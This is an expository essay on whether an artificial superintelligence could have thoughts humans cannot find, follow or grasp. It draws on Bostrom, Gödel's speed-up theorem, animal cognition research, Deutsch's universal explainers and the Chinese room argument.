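# Could an artificial mind think thoughts that humans cannot?

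## What would count as a thought that humans cannot think?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in almost every field they care about. An artificial mind could become superintelligent by thinking as humans do but faster, or by thinking better, with methods, concepts or a mental make-up that humans lack. Philosophers, mathematicians and AI researchers disagree about whether a mind that thinks better would have some ideas that humans could never understand.

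A puzzle shows the difference between the two kinds of lead. A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners sawn off has sixty-two squares. Can thirty-one dominoes cover it, if each covers two neighbouring squares? Suppose someone works on this at a thousand times normal speed. In one day she gets through nearly three years' worth of attempts. All of them fail, but until she has tried every possible layout she does not know whether the next one will work. A second person works at ordinary speed but gets a hint to look at the colours, and he solves the puzzle in about a minute. Every domino covers one dark square and one light one. The two missing corners have the same colour, so the board has thirty-two squares of one colour and thirty of the other, and dominoes cannot cover it. The fast worker could still find the answer by finishing her search or noticing the colours herself, but her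 speed did not give her the idea.

### Three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the two kinds of lead their usual names and added a third. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018), a paper on holding machines to human limits, quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

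Speed is by far the easiest of these to define, because it has a unit. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in about a tenth of the time. Ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the work. It is not at all obvious what it would mean to multiply someone's *quality* of thought by ten. The notes also compare a thinker to a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones, and they suggest that working as a collective is mostly a means of becoming faster or better. If that is right, speed and quality are the two basic ways for one mind to surpass another, and people usually mean quality when they talk about thoughts beyond us.

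The word "qualitatively" is hard to pin down, though. At one point Trazzi and Yampolskiy count a machine as qualitatively superintelligent if it has enough storage to keep a copy of Wikipedia always available. That would give the machine a very good memory, but we wouldn't say that a person had acquired a new way of thinking by keeping an encyclopaedia on the shelf.

Bostrom meant something closer to the chessboard hint. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that shares its title with his 2014 book, lists the advantages that machines would have over brains. The obvious one is speed, since an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. Machines might also have better computational architectures (the overall plan by which a system processes information) and better learning algorithms. Bostrom called these last two advantages "qualitative" and thought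 they might matter even more than processing power and memory, though they are harder to predict. The essay does not argue for this possibility, but the book supports it with comparisons between people and other animals, and between people with and without particular mental abilities.

### Three senses of "cannot"

Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence requires a system to be vastly smarter than people, but not to do anything that is impossible for them. People might still be able to understand the system's ideas afterwards. Summaries of the definition tend to add the impossibility. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), which argues that human intelligence is less general than it seems, describes the quality form as one that "does what humans can't". *Superintelligence 5* is more careful and refers to tasks that humans cannot do "in practice". Saying that humans "cannot" do something can mean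 at least three things.

People *cannot find* an idea if they would not discover it unaided but understand it once someone shows it to them. The colouring of the chessboard comes close. Plenty of people would never think of it, and almost all of them see its force at once. (It illustrates the sense only for an individual, of course. Some human being did think of it.)

People *cannot follow* an idea if each step is intelligible but the whole is too long, or has too many parts, for a person to take in. A proof of a billion lines would be an example, even if each line were as plain as 2 + 3 = 5. Someone who read a line every second and never slept would need almost thirty-two years to finish it. Reading a thousand times faster would cut that to under twelve days, so part of the obstacle is time. The other part is holding the pieces together in working memory, which faster reading does not enlarge.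 Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite the psychologist George Miller's classic estimate that a person's working memory holds about seven items at a given moment, give or take two.

People *cannot grasp* an idea if no amount of time, teaching or notation would let a human understand it. Philosophers call this cognitive closure, meaning that a mind's make-up prevents it from forming certain concepts. A dog, for example, can learn the way to the bank, but no training will teach it what a mortgage is. An example for humans is harder to give, since anyone who could state the idea clearly would seem to have grasped it already.

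Many disputes about superhuman thought shift from one of these senses to another. Suppose a machine solves a problem that had defeated mathematicians for a century, and its solution fills four readable pages. One person says the machine has had a thought no human could have had. Another disagrees, because any graduate student can read the four pages. They may both be right, since the first is talking about finding the solution and the second about grasping it. The reverse also happens. Someone shows that people can understand everything a machine has explained to them so far, and concludes that the machine has no advantage in kind, when the question was whether people would ever have found those things without it.

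In the discussion thread *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, one participant asks whether a quality superintelligence differs from a speed superintelligence at all. The question rests on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a very simple set of operations which, as far as anyone knows, can carry out any computation. The participant points out that a person with pencil and paper can carry out those operations too, only very slowly, so a quality superintelligence would seem to be just radically faster than a human. But "can" here means only that a person could execute the steps, given unlimited paper and time. A clerk who worked through a billion steps of someone else's program would get the right answer, but she might have no idea what it meant, and she would not have known which program to run. Whether that matters depends on whether "thinking the thought" requires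 finding it, following it, understanding it or merely producing it.

### Algorithms, concepts and representations

The claim that a machine might think *better* depends on a few technical terms. One is "algorithm", which means a procedure that reaches a result by definite steps. Several algorithms can usually do the same task. To work out 23 × 47, a child can add up twenty-three 47s, or add 20 × 47 = 940 and 3 × 47 = 141. Both methods give 1,081, but the second takes far fewer steps.

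A concept is a way of treating many different things as one kind, such as debts, prime numbers or squares of the same colour. In practice, concepts and algorithms are hard to distinguish. The hint about the chessboard supplied a concept that made a new algorithm available, which only required counting the squares of each colour.

A representation is a pattern inside a brain or computer system that stands for something. The written numerals 47 and XLVII stand for the same number, but the multiplication method taught in school works only on the first. Similarly, two minds might have the same facts about a problem, but one might find it much easier because it represents the problem differently.

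A dimension is one of the independent quantities needed to specify a point. In *Higher dimensions*, a public lecture, the mathematician Henry Cohn starts with the single number 2, which marks a point on a line. The pair (2, 3) marks a point on a plane, and (2, 3, 5) marks a point in ordinary space, five units above the plane. The point (2, 3, 5, 7) is like (2, 3, 5) but seven units along in an entirely new direction. Ordinary space has no such direction, but the mathematics works without a physical one. Anything that takes four numbers to describe is a point in four dimensions. The numbers need not be lengths. Cohn notes that a person's height, weight and age make up a point in a three-dimensional space.

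Distances carry over as well. Say that one patient is 170 centimetres tall, weighs 65 kilograms and is 30 years old, and that another measures 173, 69 and 42. The differences are 3, 4 and 12. Square them, add the squares and take the square root:

√(3² + 4² + 12²) = √169 = 13

The two patients lie 13 units apart. (Mixing centimetres with years is arbitrary, and a statistician would rescale the numbers first.) If a clinic took a thousand measurements of each patient instead of three, each patient would be a list of a thousand numbers, or a point in a thousand-dimensional space. The rule for distance would be the same, but with a thousand squares under the root. Two patients who differed by one unit on every measurement would be √1000, or about 31.6, units apart. Nobody can picture this space, but a teenager could calculate the distance. Lists this long are common. Cohn gives the example of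 a one-megapixel photograph, which needs a red, a green and a blue value for each of its million pixels and so is a point in three million dimensions.

Lists like these are also what a neural network works with. A neural network is a computer program, loosely inspired by nerve cells, that consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on; in a common design it passes on zero if the total is negative. Suppose that the input is the pair (2, 3) and the first layer has three units:

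- With weights 1 and 1, the first unit computes 2 + 3 and passes on 5.
- With weights 2 and −1, the second computes 4 − 3 and passes on 1.
- With weights 0.5 and −1, the third computes 1 − 3 = −2 and passes on 0.

The layer has turned (2, 3) into (5, 1, 0). The second list is an activation vector, which is the set of numbers a network computes at one stage of its processing, treated as a point in space. This space has three dimensions, and a layer of a thousand units would produce a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs fit a large stock of examples, so no person designed the representations inside the network.

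Words can become points too. The essay *Visualizing Representations* describes networks for language tasks in which each word started as a list with one place for every word in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the list for "cat" held a single 1 and 49,999 zeros. The network compressed this list into a couple of hundred numbers, called a word embedding, which the rest of the network used to represent the word.

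### Two meanings of "reasoning in high dimensions"

People sometimes say that AI systems "reason in thousands of dimensions" while humans are limited to three. This statement combines two claims that need different evidence.

One claim concerns reasoning *about* a high-dimensional space, where the many dimensions belong to the subject matter. People already do this. Cohn and four colleagues proved which arrangement of identical spheres fills twenty-four-dimensional space most densely. In the same lecture, he says that he wishes he could visualise a thousand dimensions but does not believe any human being can. He says the easiest way to approach higher dimensions is through algebra, where a higher dimension just means another variable. A speaker on Web of Stories, an archive of recorded interviews, recalls that as a student he asked the mathematician Andrew Gleason how to think of a high-dimensional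 space. One of Gleason's suggestions was to think of a bunch of vectors (arrows, say) and just remember that each is at right angles to all the others, a rule the student can use without picturing the space.

The other claim concerns computing *with* high-dimensional internal states, where the dimensions belong to the thinker. A network that sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs passes through activation vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, though its task has nothing to do with geometry. A brain also has high-dimensional states. Trazzi and Yampolskiy put the number of neurons in a human brain at about 100 billion, so a list of how fast each one is firing while someone decides what to have for lunch is a point in a space of 100 billion dimensions. That figure overstates the number of independent dimensions, because neurons do not all vary independently, but the same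 caution applies to the units of a network.

A system can have either ability without the other. A short program can compute the distance between two points in a thousand dimensions while holding only a few numbers at a time, by going through the coordinates one by one and keeping a running total. The network that sorts cats from dogs uses long lists of numbers internally, but it may be unable to prove any theorems about the spaces those lists belong to.

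Here too, a limit on humans can be confused with a limit on any mind. Cohn describes a short proof that reasonably dense packings of spheres exist in every dimension. The proof does not show how to arrange the spheres, and in high dimensions nobody knows how to build packings that dense. He asks whether such packings are intrinsically undescribable or whether we just lack the tools to describe them. If they are undescribable, a machine could not describe them either, so the limit would not be specific to humans. If we only lack the tools, people might fully understand a description once a machine or another mathematician found it.

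A mind could also, in principle, combine the two abilities and have the kind of feel for ten dimensions that people have for triangles. Problems about pairs and triples of numbers often become easy once someone draws them. In a video hosted by the education company Nagwa, Grant Sanderson of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown thinks it reasonable to suppose that other problems would have "clever and illuminating solutions" if we could conceive of lists of ten numbers geometrically. People might be unable to find such a solution, because no drawing suggests it, but still be able to translate it into algebra and understand it. Or they might be able to check the algebra line by line without seeing what made the solution illuminating to the other mind.

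## Can a better algorithm achieve what more speed cannot?

The fast worker could have finished her search at the chessboard, but many larger problems would take her too long, because the number of possibilities grows faster than any plausible gain in speed. This is one argument for treating quality as separate from speed. Other arguments start from mathematical logic, the gap between people and animals, and the specialised abilities of the brain.

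### Growth rates

Suppose a foundation must decide which of thirty projects to fund, and the value of each depends on which others go ahead. The most direct method is to try every combination. Each project can be funded or not, so every added project doubles the number of combinations, and thirty projects have about a billion. Twenty more projects would multiply that number by about a million, so a computer that runs a million times faster could handle about fifty projects instead of thirty in the same time. Handling a hundred would require a computer about a quadrillion times faster still.

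Bostrom put artificial neurons at a million times the speed of biological ones. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI, gives a more cautious estimate. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row to reproduce, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. In the search for the best set of projects, that speedup would let the machine consider about thirteen more projects in the same time.

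A better algorithm can save far more time than a large increase in speed. Suppose a company wants to find the duplicates among a million customer records. Comparing every record with every other takes on the order of a million squared, or a trillion, steps. Sorting the records first puts duplicates next to each other. One way to sort is to treat each record as a list of length one, merge the lists in pairs, and keep merging the results in pairs until one list remains. The lists double in length each time, so this takes about twenty rounds of a million steps each. The total is about 20 million steps, or 50,000 times fewer than comparing every pair. (In the usual notation, the two methods take n² and n log n steps.) A mind that ran 10,000 times faster but compared every pair would take about five times as long as an ordinary one that sorted. With a billion records, sorting takes about 33 million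 times fewer steps than comparing every pair.

The fast mind could often use its extra time to invent sorting. People invented sorting methods, and faster people would presumably have done it sooner. But looking for a method is itself a search. If someone tried out programs blindly, as strings of 0s and 1s, every extra digit would double the number of candidates, so a millionfold speed-up would again extend the search to programs only about twenty digits longer. People instead have a sense of where to look, and a better sense of where to look is a large part of what "quality" means. The program AlphaZero, for example, beat a conventional chess engine while examining far fewer positions per second.

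There may be no better algorithm to find. For many problems where the work doubles with each added variable, nobody knows an algorithm that avoids this growth, or whether one exists. The logician Kurt Gödel raised the question in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, which Buss (2021) reproduces in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. Gödel considered a machine that decides whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. By trial and error, the number of steps grows exponentially with n. If the number grew only in proportion to n or n², a machine could take over all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Gödel thought such slow growth entirely possible. Buss argues against it, from the premise that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together. If he is right, a better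 mind would meet the same limit as a faster one, though perhaps on larger problems.

Prediction has limits. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), by the AI researcher Kaj Sotala, discusses weather forecasts, where small errors in the initial measurements grow with time. Past a certain point, a forecaster needs more observations, which neither speed nor cleverness can replace. But people may still be far from the limit. Sotala describes a forecasting contest in which the best volunteers, most of them without special expertise in the subjects, outperformed professional analysts who had access to classified information. They were more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were at 100. One of their main techniques was to list what would have to happen for the answer to a question to be yes, and what would have to happen for it to be no. Better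 methods therefore made a large difference between people whose brains presumably ran at about the same speed, and others can learn those methods.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In the examples so far, a better algorithm has an advantage of a calculable factor. Mathematical logic has cases where the advantage exceeds any such factor. These cases concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and exact rules for deriving theorems from them. Peano arithmetic, for instance, has axioms about the whole numbers. Second-order arithmetic is stronger because its statements can also refer to sets of whole numbers.

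Gödel stated in 1936 that moving up to the stronger system can shorten proofs by more than any computable amount fixed in advance. For any rule that a computer could apply to a number, such as "raise 10 to the power of the number, and do that a thousand times over", some theorem has a proof of some length n in the stronger system, but its shortest proof in the weaker one is longer than the rule gives for n. Gödel never supplied a proof. He had measured length by the number of steps, while other logicians proved versions that count symbols. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for the number of steps in ordinary arithmetic.

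The sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols" shows how such a gap can arise. (A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros.) If there were a proof that short, the sentence would be false, and a symbol-by-symbol check of the proof could be carried out in Peano arithmetic to prove the sentence false. Peano arithmetic would then prove both the sentence and its opposite. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, there is no proof that short, and the sentence is true.

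That argument took a few lines, but it assumed that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. Without the assumption, the system can still prove the sentence by going through every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof. Nobody could write that proof down, because the visible universe has fewer than a googol atoms, and no increase in speed would help. The example is contrived, but the logician Harvey Friedman found more natural ones. One is a statement about branching diagrams that has a short proof in second-order arithmetic, while the length of its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is at least a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below.

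A mind is not a formal system with a fixed list of axioms, so the weaker and stronger systems cannot simply stand for a human and a superintelligence. A mathematician who finds Peano arithmetic too weak can switch to a stronger system, as in the argument about the googolplex, which assumed consistency. People devised both systems and can read the short proofs, so the theorem gives no example of a thought that humans cannot think. It does show that whether anyone can follow a proof may depend on the assumptions available, and that speed cannot make up for a missing assumption.

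A machine might, in principle, adopt an axiom that no human had considered and obtain short proofs of results that are out of reach without it. People could follow every step of these proofs but would have no reason to accept the conclusions unless they had a reason to believe the axiom. The short proofs would not be reason enough, because an inconsistent system has short proofs of every statement. The theorem doesn't show which axioms to believe. The machine would have the same difficulty, because there would always be a stronger system with the same advantage over the one it adopted.

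### Dogs, chimpanzees and people

Most people who find the idea of a better kind of mind convincing are probably persuaded by comparisons with animals rather than by logic. The best-known comparison is in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. To illustrate the advantage of speed alone, Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Over years of his own time, the prisoner would surely find a way to talk himself free. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity". Speeding up a mind like ours would not be enough to produce what he called "strong superhumanity". To show why, he imagined a dog with an enormously fast brain and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He added that the outcome might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind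 first.

Four years later, in the mailing-list message *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) proposed a way to get genius out of dogs after all. He imagines teaching twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as input and paw pushes as output, then copying their brains into a very fast computer. The simulated dogs run up and down a virtual tape of instructions, and the majority's response is used at each step in case some of them get bored. If the tape holds a program for general intelligence, or a simulation of a human genius, the dogs would produce works of genius.

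The joke's serious point is that speed plus the right program can do anything the program can do. But the insight comes from the program, and the poodles would understand it no better than the clerk who worked through a billion steps of someone else's program. On that reading, Bostrom's recipe is a very elaborate form of Vinge's rewiring. A human, unlike a poodle, might write or understand the program, but whether that matters depends on what follows from being able to carry out any computation.

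Chimpanzees are a harder case because their brains have the same general plan as ours, yet only humans have produced algebra and aeroplanes. If a fairly small change in the brain made that much difference, perhaps another change could put a machine as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. The strength of this argument depends on what the first change was.

Cantlon and Piantadosi's *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024) argues that humans differ from apes in how much information they can process, meaning that our brains can store more information per unit of time and pass more of it between memory, attention and learning. It rejects the idea that humans acquired a special faculty that apes lack, such as grammar or an understanding of other minds. Apes show the beginnings of almost every supposedly unique ability, but fall behind as the load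 increases. Trained chimpanzees generally performed within the human range at recalling the positions of five numerals flashed briefly on a screen, but with six numerals they were 65% accurate, compared with 80% for people. When picking the odd one out of three objects, chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy, while six-year-old children took 96.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how more of the same could lead to something new, or in their words, how "differences in degree yield differences in kind". Nobody can see the repetition in ABAB from AB or even ABA, so a learner that can hold only three items at once will never detect it, however many examples it sees. In their computer model, learners that could hold fewer than four or five items could do little except memorise what they saw, because hardly any sequence that short has a rule simpler than the sequence itself. Similarly,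 a theorem about computers shows that a machine with more memory, relative to the size of its input, can solve more problems.

This weakens one form of the animal argument, because on this account animals aren't missing a faculty. But it doesn't support the view that only speed matters. Capacity is partly a rate, but the ABAB example depends mostly on memory, and a learner with three memory slots doesn't gain more by running faster. People have such limits too. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for humans to comprehend, and that adults struggle with nested clauses. "The letter the clerk the manager hired lost arrived" is grammatical, but most readers will need to reread it. (The manager hired a clerk, the clerk lost a letter, and the letter arrived.) A machine with more memory might immediately understand a sentence with ten such layers. But a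 person could work it out with pencil and paper, so this is at most a thought that people cannot follow unaided.

Another view is that much of the gap between chimpanzees and humans comes from culture rather than individual brains. In *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), Henrich and Muthukrishna, who study cultural evolution, reject the "myth of the heroic brain" and argue that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and across generations, not from innate brainpower. Their earlier paper, *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), describes societies as "collective brains" whose members mostly learn from each other. If they are right, comparing a chimpanzee with a modern engineer exaggerates what a change in the brain can do. It would be fairer to compare the chimpanzee with a human who grew up without language or teachers, and it is far from clear that such a human would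 invent calculus even in a thousand years.

Culture can't be the whole explanation, however. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a project that gave a bonobo and a child similar language training from the age of three months. During nine months of tests when both were about two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 meaningful units, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo could tell a request to put water in the Coke from one to put Coke in the water, but he had trouble with requests that joined two things, such as giving someone the peas and the sweet potatoes. Something about the human brain lets it take advantage of the culture around it. Cantlon and Piantadosi present their account as complementing the cultural one, but nobody knows how much each explains.

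The comparison also encourages people to rank dogs, chimpanzees, humans and machines on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, rejects this scale. It argues that excellent performance on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify assuming broad abilities, and that odd errors don't by themselves rule out outstanding general intelligence. A machine might therefore far surpass people in some respects and fall short of them in others. It could still have superhuman thoughts in particular fields, but "as we are to dogs, so it will be to us" becomes a much less informative comparison.

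### Faculties that people lack

Bostrom's 2014 book makes an argument that doesn't depend on the ladder. Some people who otherwise function well have a narrow deficit. Those with congenital amusia cannot recognise or hum a simple tune, and others have trouble specifically with social situations. Bostrom inferred that these skills depend on specialised brain circuits and not just on general intelligence. If so, a species that lacked the circuits for music might never suspect that it was missing anything. There could likewise be other skills that depend on circuits no human has. Bostrom called these "possible but non-realized cognitive talents".

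The first half of the inference is weaker than it looks, because a selective deficit can reveal a faculty that people acquired. After a stroke, some people lose the ability to read but can still speak and write. Writing is only about five thousand years old, which is too recent for evolution to have built a reading circuit, so the brain must form one through practice. Humans may therefore be able to train themselves into talents that nobody has yet. Even if amusia does point to an inborn circuit, it shows only that a person can lack one talent and still have others. It doesn't show which other talents are possible, or whether they would let people think new ideas or only make familiar ones easier.

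Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, suggested giving an AI a sensory modality for computer programs. His *Levels of organization in general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) divides a general intelligence into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A sensory modality, such as sight, turns raw signals into features that the rest of the mind can use. *Sensory modality for code*, an essay inspired by this work, introduces the idea with robot football, where a system has to turn the signals from an overhead camera into the movements of the ball and the players. In an earlier mailing-list post, *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000), Yudkowsky intended the analogy with the visual cortex to be exact. The module would notice simple features of code, then larger ones made up of them, much as the visual system does with edges and shapes, but it would not design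 programs.

One of Yudkowsky's examples uses the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), each of which is the sum of the two before it. One program starts at the beginning and keeps adding. Another works backwards, finding the tenth number by calling itself to find the ninth and the eighth, and so on down. He wanted the AI to perceive these as the same piece of code, as we recognise a cup from two angles. But to find the fiftieth number, the first program needs 48 additions and the simplest version of the second needs more than 12 billion. An AI with a really useful sense for code would immediately notice both the equivalence and the difference in work, whereas a human programmer has to reason them out. It might also spot many bugs at a glance. Programmers already know how to prove that a program is correct, but doing it by hand usually takes too long to be worthwhile.

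Sotala surveyed the advantages digital minds might have over people and grouped them into four kinds. Such minds might run on better hardware. They might improve themselves by changing their algorithms, adding new mental modules or altering their own motivation. They might cooperate better, because they could copy themselves and transfer skills directly. And they might be free of some human handicaps, including limited memory and biased reasoning. Much of this is a matter of speed, number or convenience, but better algorithms and new modules come closest to the qualitative advantage at issue here.

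Sotala's 2016 paper also gives a reason to expect machines to develop faculties like ours. Human experts learn to pick out the smallest set of cues that tells them what to do. An experienced firefighter, for example, recognises a type of fire and knows how to respond without comparing all the options. Machine learning also aims to find the few features that matter, so the two may arrive at roughly similar representations. This seems plausible where a few cues are enough. But if a task depends on two hundred cues at once, a human expert has to simplify it in a way that a machine may not need to. The same paper concludes that AI might master fields that are currently too hard for people.

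People may already have some of these missing talents in the form of tools. Yudkowsky himself asked whether a spreadsheet is a "budgetary cortex". Bostrom counts notepads, spreadsheets and visualisation software as ways of raising a person's effective intelligence. Vinge thought in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. Language does something similar. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that someone who knows the word "aunt" can use it without spelling out the family relations that define it, so a complicated idea takes up only one place in memory. Chimpanzees also find it easier to reason about relations between relations once they have learned symbols for "same" and "different".

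A spreadsheet is connected to its user only through the eyes and hands. It can add up a thousand rows, and the user sees the total. The visual cortex, by contrast, automatically makes shapes, distances and faces available to the rest of the mind all at once. Cantlon and Piantadosi similarly argue that, in evolution, an improvement in one ability is of little use unless its results can reach the systems for learning, memory and inference. Software engineers face the same problem. In a 1987 essay on why software is hard to build, Fred Brooks observed that programs cannot be visualised as buildings can, and that any one diagram covers only a small part of a program. With enough diagrams, a team can usually work out what the program does, piece by piece, but they may never get the view of the whole that would have suggested a better design.

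## If humans can carry out any computation, is any thought beyond them?

Some scientists think that no machine could have thoughts beyond ours, because people can already carry out any computation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program.
2. A mind is a program.
3. So a person can carry out every step that an artificial mind takes.
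4. So an artificial mind can differ from a human one only in speed and memory.

Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and eraser "is in effect a universal machine". A universal machine can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.

In a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used universality to argue against the comparison with dogs. He argued that computational power has a ceiling. A Turing machine can do far more than a finite automaton, a simpler machine with a fixed amount of memory, but in his view no machine is that far above a Turing machine. Past a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, and only their speeds differ. People who thought ten thousand times faster than we do would be impressive, but we could still understand their history by playing it "in extreme slow motion".

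### Is a mind a program?

This is disputed for human minds. The Church-Turing thesis, often cited in support, concerns what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* calls effective or mechanical methods, roughly those a clerk could follow without any insight. It doesn't cover everything a physical object might do. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) quotes his colleague Jack Copeland, who calls it a "myth" that Turing proved in 1936 a universal machine can simulate any machine at all.

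So the argument needs another premise, which the physicist David Deutsch takes from physics. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he writes that a program can in principle emulate, in as much detail as anyone likes, everything that the laws of physics require objects to do. Brains are physical objects, so the claim covers them. Others, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, deny that any program could match a human mathematician.

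Whether Penrose is right matters less here than it seems to. An artificial mind that runs on an ordinary computer is a program, because people built it as one. If Penrose were right, people could do something that the machine could not, which would give us little reason to think the machine's thoughts are beyond us. The argument also covers quantum computers, since a person with a pencil can simulate one, although the simulation might take exponentially longer. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a person who carries out the steps of a program also has the thought.

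### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch defends a stronger claim in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The discussion thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces the main passages, including his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up for it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack something that no automation could supply, he argues, then Rees is claiming that the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

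On this view, people are "universal explainers", who can explain anything that can be explained. Deutsch's guess (his word) is that every AI that really thinks will also be a person and a universal explainer. If he is right, no AI would have a higher type of mind than ours.

One of his supporters, in the essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, says that this follows from the Church-Turing thesis. Deutsch's own argument has two parts, which he lays out in *David Deutsch*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The first is about hardware and is the universality argument. The second is about software and concerns explanation. He needs the second because a laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and nobody thinks that this makes it an explainer. In a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Creative blocks*, Deutsch says that what sets human brains apart is "qualitatively different"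 from everything else that programs do. He also holds, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), that our ancestors were "barely people" for most of the history of the species, and that their brains were not the reason. If so, they had universal hardware for a very long time but explained very little.

The claim about computation has much stronger support than the claim about explanation. Mathematicians have proved that many models of computation can compute exactly the same things, and nobody has found a realistic model that can compute more. There is no comparable theorem about explanation, because nobody has defined "explain" precisely enough to prove one. People have explained a great deal, including things far removed from anything their ancestors needed to survive. That is some evidence for a threshold, but we would also expect it if human understanding were broad but limited,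 and we hadn't reached the limit or hadn't noticed it.

When Patel asked what could falsify the theory, Deutsch said that no experiment could, because it is a philosophical theory. He argues that anyone who claims that human understanding has a limit must explain why the limit exists. Logicians can explain why no procedure can decide certain mathematical statements. Merely suggesting that some things may be beyond us doesn't explain why they would be, and he points out that one could say the same about anything.

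This is a fair demand to make of someone who names a particular limit, and philosophers such as Colin McGinn have tried to meet it. But a limit could exist even if we couldn't explain it, and the people subject to it would be badly placed to explain it. In his reply to Rees, Deutsch also overlooks the possibility that the world is explicable to some minds and not to others. Physicists understand quantum theory and chimpanzees don't, for example, and there is nothing supernatural about that.

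Patel also doubted that people with very low literacy could explain quantum computing. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch said they could, apart from people with brain damage. He attributed the obstacle to culture and to what people want to learn, and compared it to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Patel was not convinced, and cited the similar IQ scores of identical twins who grew up apart. If Patel is right, some people cannot understand ideas that others can, and at most some humans are universal explainers.

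### The man in the Chinese room

If a theory says that doing certain things produces understanding, the philosopher John Searle suggested testing it by imagining doing those things oneself (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Chinese Room Argument*). In his example, someone who knows only English sits alone in a room and follows English instructions for manipulating strings of Chinese characters. To people outside, somebody in the room seems to understand Chinese, but the person inside does not. Searle concluded that computers don't understand language either, however well they seem to converse.

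Many people reject that conclusion. A common reply is that the whole system of man, instructions and paper understands Chinese, even though the man does not. We don't need to settle this dispute here, because both sides accept that *the man* doesn't understand, and the universality argument works only if he does. If he carried out the program of a superhuman mind, its thoughts might occur in the room without occurring to him.

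One commenter in the thread on universal explainers uses this argument against a remark of Einstein's that Deutsch quotes, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If understanding belongs to the combination of person and pencil, it need not belong to the person alone. The commenter thinks Einstein's own case was different, because he took the important results back into his head and could reason further with them.

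The same commenter gives the example of himself in kindergarten. He knew enough arithmetic to have learned the rules of Boolean logic, which combine true and false values by "and", "or" and "not" and can describe any computer's circuits. So he could have performed any operation, but he would not have known why he was performing it or how it related to anything else. If he had forgotten a rule, he could not have worked it out again and might not have noticed it was gone.

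Those are good signs of what understanding adds to following the rules. But the boy grew up and learned what the rules were for, so his early failure to understand them did not prove that he never could.

### Six thousand years for a word fragment

It is easy to say that a person could run the program of a modern AI by hand, and less easy to appreciate how long it would take. A language model produces text one fragment of a word at a time. Suppose that it uses 100 billion weights for each fragment (engineers call these its active parameters). As in the small network with three units, each weight requires one multiplication and about one addition, which makes some 200 billion operations. At one operation a second, without sleep:

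200,000,000,000 seconds ÷ 31,557,600 seconds in a year ≈ 6,300 years

Someone who began more than a thousand years before writing was invented would be finishing the first fragment about now. A short answer of 300 fragments would take 1.9 million years. At 500 numbers to the page, the weights alone would fill half a million 400-page books.

One operation a second is also optimistic. Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* includes an imaginary conversation in which a questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. At that pace, a single fragment would take 190,000 years. A clerk who made only one mistake per million operations would still make 200,000 mistakes per fragment, and checking the work would take even more time.

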